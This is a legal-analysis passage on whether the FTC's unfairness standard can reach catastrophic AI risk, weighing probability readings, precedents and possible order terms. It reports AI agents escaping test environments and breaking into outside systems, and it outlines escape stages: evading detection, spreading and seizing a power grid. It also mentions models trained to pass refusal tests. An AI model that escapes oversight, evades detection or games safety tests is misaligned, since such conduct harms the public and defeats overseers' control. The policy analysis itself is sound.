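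| D-Link (2017) | Federal district judge | None identified | Well-known flaws, vague press reports | Spying and theft in thousands of homes | Unfairness claim dismissed |
| TransUnion (2021) | Supreme Court | False alerts about 1,853 people sent to businesses | Alerts sent on nearly a quarter of the class in seven months | The same false label for 6,332 more people | No damages for the 6,332 over the alerts |
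| Kochava (2024) | Federal district judge | Data sold, no victim identified | Misuse of similar data by others | Exposure of up to 300 million people | Claim went ahead, then settled |
| Rytr (2025) | FTC Commissioners | None identified | Customers' mass-produced reviews | Small losses for an unknown number of shoppers | Settlement set aside |
| FTC investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) | Nobody yet | Break-ins at outside organizations | Incident records and simulated tests | Unknown | No complaint by early December |
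| California v. OpenAI (2026) | Nobody yet | Two weeks of repairs at Hugging Face | More than 80 losses of control | Up to a "catastrophic" loss of control | Pending |

The FTC did not win a contested final decision in any of these cases that rested only on future injury and survived an appeal. The Commissioners came closest in LabMD, but they also found that the leak was an injury in itself, and the Eleventh Circuit vacated their order. Kochava is the only case here in which a court let an unfairness claim proceed without an identified victim. But Judge Winmill decided only that the claim was plausible, and he accepted a completed privacy injury as a second basis for it.

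The FTC has had more success with pure risk when the company did not fight. One example is the 1973 settlement over free razor blades. Another is the 1977 settlement with Uncle Ben's, the rice company, over a television commercial that showed a child cooking without an adult, because other children might copy the child. The Commissioners mentioned the Uncle Ben's settlement in the tractor decision, *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984).

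Those dangers would have hurt people one at a time. The law is harder to apply to a catastrophe that would hurt very many people at once, even when the expected number of victims is the same.

### Thirteen injuries, or almost certainly none

International Harvester built gasoline tractors with the fuel tank in front of the driver, above and behind the engine. Heat from the engine raised the pressure in the tank, and if a driver loosened the cap while the tractor was hot, gasoline could shoot up to 20 feet into the air and catch fire. The company's manuals told drivers not to loosen the cap on a hot tractor but did not explain why, and farmers did it many times without realizing the danger. The company did not send owners a full warning until 1980.

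The Commissioners counted 12 accidents with injuries among about 1.3 million tractors over more than 40 years, or roughly one for every 108,000 tractors. They thought this rate was too low for a deception claim, because a tractor with such a small risk is still fit for normal use. But they found the failure to warn unfair after comparing costs and benefits. The company's eventual warning campaign cost about $2.8 million, or about $233,000 per accident if it could have prevented all 12.

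The risk in this precedent was roughly one in 100,000 per tractor. With 1.3 million tractors, we would expect about 13 injuries, and the chance that nobody gets hurt is only about one in 440,000. Although any particular driver is very unlikely to be injured, it is almost certain that at least one will be, so even a judge who reads "likely" as "probable" could call such an injury likely.

Now suppose there is a one in 100,000 chance of a single event that would injure all 1.3 million people. The expected number of injuries is again 13, but there is a 99.999% chance that nobody gets hurt.

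Exposing more people to a risk makes an injury more likely if their risks are independent. A farmer who loosens a fuel cap in Iowa does not affect a farmer in Kansas, so each additional tractor makes it more likely that someone will be burned. If one power grid failure would injure everyone, adding people makes the disaster larger but no more likely.

International Harvester therefore supports action against a spread risk much better than action against a single-event risk. The Commissioners did not have to treat an improbable injury as likely, because the injuries had already happened. They also had decades of accidents to calculate the odds from, and no such record exists for a single event that has never happened.

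The case is still somewhat useful to an enforcer worried about a single event. The Commissioners said that if they had no experience of a danger, they would assess it from "the most probative indirect evidence" available. They also accepted that a very severe harm to a few people can be substantial. These statements concern how to measure a risk and judge the size of an injury, and do not address how probable a catastrophe must be.

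The remedy was also modest. The complaint alleged only that the company should have told people about the danger, not that the tractors were defective. Ordering a company to stop making a product would go much further. The FTC found a violation but issued no order, because the company had stopped making gasoline tractors and had already sent its warning.

AI systems can create both kinds of risk. If a developer runs thousands of separate tests and an agent occasionally breaks into someone's computer, the risk resembles the tractors'. If millions of devices rely on the same flawed model, one attack could affect them all on the same day.

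### The period over which the risk counts

Section 5(n) does not specify the period over which injury must be likely. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance is about 10% over ten years and passes 50% after 69 years. A judge who would call the catastrophe unlikely over the next year could therefore call it probable over the next seventy.

Even for the tractors, how likely harm seems depends on the period chosen. Twelve accidents in 40 years is about one every three years, so the chance that anyone would be hurt in a given year was only about 26%. The company preferred to count hours of use, which makes the danger from the same tractors sound negligible. Commissioner Paul Rand Dixon, who voted against bringing the case, noted the company's claim that there had been one reported geyser, meaning gasoline shooting out of an opened tank, for every 500 million hours.

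Judges have sometimes assessed the likelihood of harm over a short period. In its 2016 stay order in LabMD, the Eleventh Circuit thought it improbable that someone who had left the patient file unused for years would misuse it before the appeal ended. That period made sense because the judges were deciding only whether to pause the FTC's order during the appeal, but it would make less sense for deciding whether a practice is unfair.

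A long period is also hard to defend. FTC orders often last 20 years, but a 1% annual risk adds up to only about 18% over that time. The annual risk would have to be about 3.4% for the total to reach 50%.

The most sensible choice is the period for which the practice would continue to endanger people if the FTC did nothing. The Commissioners similarly wrote in International Harvester that a company's duty should ordinarily last "as long as the risk of harm exists." A tractor can stay in use for decades, but AI developers change their models and tests much more often, so a method of testing might last only two or three years. The FTC could not reach 50% by assuming that the company would use the same method until the 2090s.

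It also can't assume that the annual risk will stay the same. Better safeguards could reduce it, and more capable models could increase it.

### Applying the readings and the pleading rulings

Suppose the FTC can prove that a developer's tests carry a 1% chance each year of an event that would injure a million people, and that the developer will use those tests for three years. The total chance is about 3%, and the expected number of victims is about 30,000.

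The FTC loses on the "probable" reading, even if consumers are considered as a group, because there is a 97% chance that the whole group escapes harm. The agency would lose even if the developer could remove the danger for $10, since the judge would never get to compare costs and benefits. The Eleventh Circuit's 2016 view that "likely" does not include a low likelihood leads to the same result, although that ruling does not bind later judges.

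The FTC would have a good chance of winning under the "significant risk" reading. In LabMD, the Commissioners said a large potential injury can make a practice unfair even when its likelihood is low. A 3% chance of injuring a million people fits that description well. But the Commissioners set no minimum probability, so the developer could still argue that 3% is not significant.

Judges Donato and Winmill would ask for facts before reaching this dispute. Both dismissed complaints that relied on what "could" happen, so the FTC would have to explain how its tests, incident records or expert evidence support the 3% figure, not just describe an AI agent shutting down a hospital.

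Winmill's remark that plausibility is not a probability requirement concerned how confident a judge must be in the FTC's allegations, not how likely the injury must be. Under the "probable" reading, a judge would still have to dismiss the case even if the FTC had perfect evidence that the chance of a catastrophe was exactly 3%.

The FTC saved its case against Kochava partly by describing what other people had done with similar data. It cannot offer such examples for an AI catastrophe that has never happened. The developer would cite the lack of any such event in its defense, and D-Link made a similar argument, but that absence is weak evidence of safety when the event would be rare anyway.

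Other laws are better suited to such risks. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld limits on leaded gasoline under a law covering emissions that "will endanger" public health. The judges wrote that the phrase could include "a lesser risk of a greater harm." The FTC can use the case to show that weighing probability against severity is a familiar way to deal with danger. But its opponents have a strong argument that Congress could have written "endanger" in Section 5(n) and instead wrote "likely to cause."

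### Could any tiny probability be enough?

The main objection to the "significant risk" reading is that it seems to have no limit. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to eight expected deaths, or an expected loss of $80 million at $10 million per death. If the FTC could rely on such calculations, it could stop almost any product by imagining a bad enough disaster.

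Philosophers call a similar problem "Pascal's mugging." A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you tomorrow with an astronomical reward. However small the chance that the stranger is honest, a large enough promised reward makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Most people think something is wrong with that calculation.

One answer is to require a minimum level of risk, which the word "significant" already suggests. The Supreme Court had discussed that word in July 1980, five months before the FTC's Policy Statement, in a case about benzene, a chemical that causes cancer. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of dying from gasoline vapors significant.

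Stevens wrote for only four justices and about a workplace safety law, but judges can start from his examples. The examples don't show how to treat risks between one in a thousand and one in a billion, which is a very wide range. They also concern the risk to one person. A one in a thousand chance that everyone dies is much more serious than the same chance that one worker does, so a minimum probability designed for individual risks may be too high for catastrophic ones.

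A fixed minimum would also be easy to evade. If the FTC could act only on risks of at least 1%, a developer could divide a dangerous program into ten projects with a 0.2% risk each. To prevent this, a judge would have to look at the program as a whole.

A better answer is to require evidence for the estimate. In International Harvester, the Commissioners rejected the idea of risk without any measure of probability, because in that sense "everyone is 'at risk' at every moment." Someone who claims a one in a billion chance of human extinction usually can't explain why it isn't one in a trillion. With the smaller number, the expected deaths fall from eight to 0.008 and the expected loss from $80 million to $80,000, so the calculation is not a sound basis for a legal order when the probability is a guess.

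This requirement excludes invented disasters without setting an arbitrary cutoff. But a judge might apply it too strictly and accept only accident records, which would exclude every new catastrophe. The Commissioners avoid that result by being willing to consider indirect evidence.

The FTC must also consider benefits. If remote harms count, remote benefits should too, and the same AI system might have a tiny chance of preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone. Nobody can reliably compare two such chances, so a sensible judge would set both aside and consider the effects that the evidence supports.

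Weighing harms against benefits works well once the evidence has excluded the wildest claims. Without that step, a large enough imagined harm will outweigh any ordinary benefit. In International Harvester, the Commissioners did not put an exact value on a life, and they gave consumers the benefit of the doubt on physical safety. But they said they would not make a company spend millions of dollars "to prevent a bruised elbow."

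Together, these replies refute the objection to a properly limited "significant risk" reading. The objection also gives little support to the "probable" reading, because a law can ignore a one in a billion chance of harm without requiring a chance above 50%. Still, the "probable" reading would be harder for an agency to abuse.

### Smaller incidents as evidence

An enforcer could try to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from smaller incidents, which would have been fairly easy with the tractors. Estimates of the number of reported geysers ranged from about 30 to 60, and 12 accidents hurt someone. Roughly 20% to 40% of reported geysers therefore caused an injury, so someone who knew how often geysers happened could have predicted how often people would get hurt.

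Nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI. OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times, and none of those incidents became a catastrophe. If the incidents were all alike, that record would make it hard to believe that the chance of a catastrophe was above about 3.7% per incident. But a judge could not tell from that record whether the chance was one in a million or 1%. At 1%, a catastrophe would be slightly more likely than not over another 80 incidents.

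To cause a catastrophe, an agent might have to escape from its test, avoid detection, spread to other computers and take control of something vital such as a power grid. More detailed records of how often agents get past each stage would let investigators estimate the chance that one gets past them all. Engineers have used this method for nuclear power plants since the 1970s, combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts to estimate the chance of a meltdown.

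The method is less reliable for AI agents than for equipment such as pumps, because the stages may not be independent. An agent that gets through one stage may look for a way through the next, and one that is good at escaping is probably also good at spreading. An estimate that treats the stages as unrelated could be far too low.

Small incidents are therefore good evidence that safeguards fail and that similar incidents will happen again. They are much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, unless some of them nearly became one.

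### Risk reports and expert estimates

A developer's own assessment may be more persuasive than an enforcer's estimate, because the developer knows its systems best. In federal court, the other side can generally use a company's statements as evidence against it.

But these statements may be too imprecise for the FTC. In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It rated this risk very low but not completely negligible. That conclusion helps Anthropic under the "probable" reading. Under the "significant risk" reading, the FTC could argue that even a very low risk matters when the harm is enormous, but it would need to know roughly how low the risk is.

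Anthropic's warning to investors about "existential risks to humanity" is weaker evidence. Companies have good reason to disclose every danger they can think of, since investors may sue over one they left out. The warning shows that Anthropic took the possibility seriously, but not that it thought the event was likely. Internal estimates would be more useful, as would the summaries of catastrophic risk that large developers must send to California under SB 53.

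Outside experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%.

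More recent statements still conflict. In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread through society slowly and that people can keep control of it. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI at 25%. In 2026, California's complaint quoted current and former OpenAI employees who saw a meaningful risk of losing control of AI in the very near term.

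Narayanan and Kapoor also argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. A life insurer can predict deaths from millions of earlier ones, but there are no earlier human extinctions to learn from and no accepted theory for calculating the chance of one, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgment. Federal judges must exclude expert testimony that does not rest on reliable methods, so a developer would have a good argument for excluding most of these estimates.

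The disagreement over the estimates matters less than which test the judges apply. Even Amodei's 25% is well below 50%, so none of these estimates would meet the "probable" reading. But the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, and the FTC could build a serious argument on that figure alone if judges accepted the "significant risk" reading.

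A bigger problem is that the experts estimated the danger from AI as a whole, over decades, while Section 5(n) requires the FTC to show that a particular practice is likely to cause injury. Suppose experts agreed that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, and that one developer's tests account for a fiftieth of that danger. The risk from the tests would be 0.1%. The FTC would have to justify both the 5% and the one-fiftieth, and none of these surveys or forecasts helps establish the one-fiftieth.

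Expert testimony about the defendant's own systems would probably persuade a judge more than any estimate of the chance of human extinction. A specialist who had examined a developer's test environments, for example, could explain how an agent might escape and how far it could get.

### Pleading a smaller, likelier injury

The FTC may be able to avoid these difficulties by basing its case on a smaller harm. It could allege that a developer's tests are likely to lead to more break-ins, which would cost people money or expose their data. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported the FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic under a headline about "consumer harms," which suggests the agency may be doing this.

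Basing a case on the smaller harm works well when the same safeguard would also prevent the catastrophe. An AI agent that can't reach the internet can't steal a company's customer records or attack a power grid. The FTC could win an order based on the risk of theft, and the public would also get some protection against the larger danger.

Waiting for minor incidents before acting works less well for a danger that produces no smaller harms first. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon might cause no injury until it causes a terrible one, so the FTC could wait years for minor incidents that never happen.

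The approach also limits how much the FTC can ask for. Suppose break-ins are likely to cost consumers $5 million a year, and better isolation would cost $1 million. The FTC should win on that comparison. But if only a year-long delay costing $500 million would prevent a disaster, the $5 million injury can't justify the delay. A 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster could, because the expected loss is $1 billion.

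No court seems to have decided whether the FTC could include the disaster at that stage, but the statute's wording favors the developer. Under Section 5(n), a practice's benefits are weighed against the injury that it "causes or is likely to cause." If "likely" means "probable," this seems to exclude an unlikely disaster, even after the FTC has shown that a smaller injury is likely. The FTC could reply that the Third Circuit's cost-benefit test in Wyndham weighs the probability of a harm together with its size.

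Law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a related strategy for private lawsuits in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil points out that the threat of liability may not deter developers, because a catastrophe could bankrupt them or leave nobody able to sue. He would have courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The FTC can't award punitive damages under Section 5, but it could use the same reasoning to choose its cases, starting with the incidents that came closest to disaster.

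### What an order could require

Even if the FTC won, it would need an order that a court could enforce. In the FTC's *Order Denying Respondent LabMD, Inc.'s Application for Stay of Final Order*, the Commissioners defended their broad wording by saying that "reasonableness" was a practical standard that benefited LabMD, because a small company with an unplugged computer would have to do much less than a large one. They added that FTC settlements had used the same core terms for more than a decade.

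The Eleventh Circuit held that the FTC's order requiring LabMD to maintain reasonable data security was too vague to enforce. A similar order to protect the public against "unreasonable catastrophic risks" would be even harder to enforce, because security experts agree on many basic precautions, such as strong passwords, while AI experts agree much less about what would prevent a catastrophe.

Tjoflat (2018), in *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, thought a court could have enforced an order that dealt only with unauthorized programs. Such an order names a result and leaves the company to decide how to achieve it. The FTC could write similar terms for an AI developer:

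| Term | What would prove a violation |
|---|---|
| No agent in a cybersecurity test may be able to reach the public internet | A log of a connection to an outside computer |
| An outside firm must try to break out of each test environment before the developer uses it | A missing or late report |
| Staff must be able to stop every running agent within one minute | A failed drill |
| The developer must notify any organization whose systems an agent enters within 48 hours of finding out | The date on the notice |

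A judge could check each of these without deciding which expert has the better theory of AI safety. The ban on internet access would also cover escape routes nobody has thought of yet. This matters because OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown weakness.

A developer could object that it might violate such an order despite taking every precaution. It would have some protection, because Tjoflat noted that the FTC must show a company "had the ability to comply" before a court holds it in civil contempt. The ban would also need an exception for useful safety tests that require access to the live internet. The order could allow them if an outside reviewer approved the safeguards in advance.

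Specific terms will go out of date, which is one reason the FTC preferred broad ones. But the agency can reopen its orders when circumstances change, as it did with Rytr. Tjoflat objected to adding new requirements at a contempt hearing, after the FTC had accused the company of disobeying the old ones. That objection would not apply if the FTC changed the order first and gave the developer time to comply.

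A specific order is harder to write when the danger comes from what a model knows. The FTC could forbid a developer to release a model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons, but experts might disagree about what counts as such help. It could instead require the model to refuse 99.9% of the requests on a fixed list. A judge could easily check that, but the developer could train the model to pass the test, and a determined user could ask for something not on the list.

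The FTC could also write a rule for all AI developers. Federal law requires such rules to define unfair practices "with specificity," and the agency can seek penalties from companies that knowingly break them. A rule would spare the FTC from suing one company at a time, but the agency would still have to satisfy Section 5(n), including its "likely to cause" standard.

Legal scholars seem to have written little about using the unfairness test against catastrophic AI risk. *Unfair Artificial Intelligence*, by Selbst and a co-author, comes fairly close with a "risk mitigation approach" to discriminatory AI, adapted from the FTC's data security cases. This approach suits discrimination better than catastrophe because a biased hiring program harms many applicants separately, and investigators can compare its rejection rates across groups.

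The major questions doctrine is another possible challenge to the FTC's authority. Under this doctrine, the Supreme Court requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of vast economic or political importance. An order to isolate one company's tests would probably not raise that problem, but an order to stop developing advanced AI almost certainly would. The FTC would then have to find clear permission for the order in the statute's single word "unfair."
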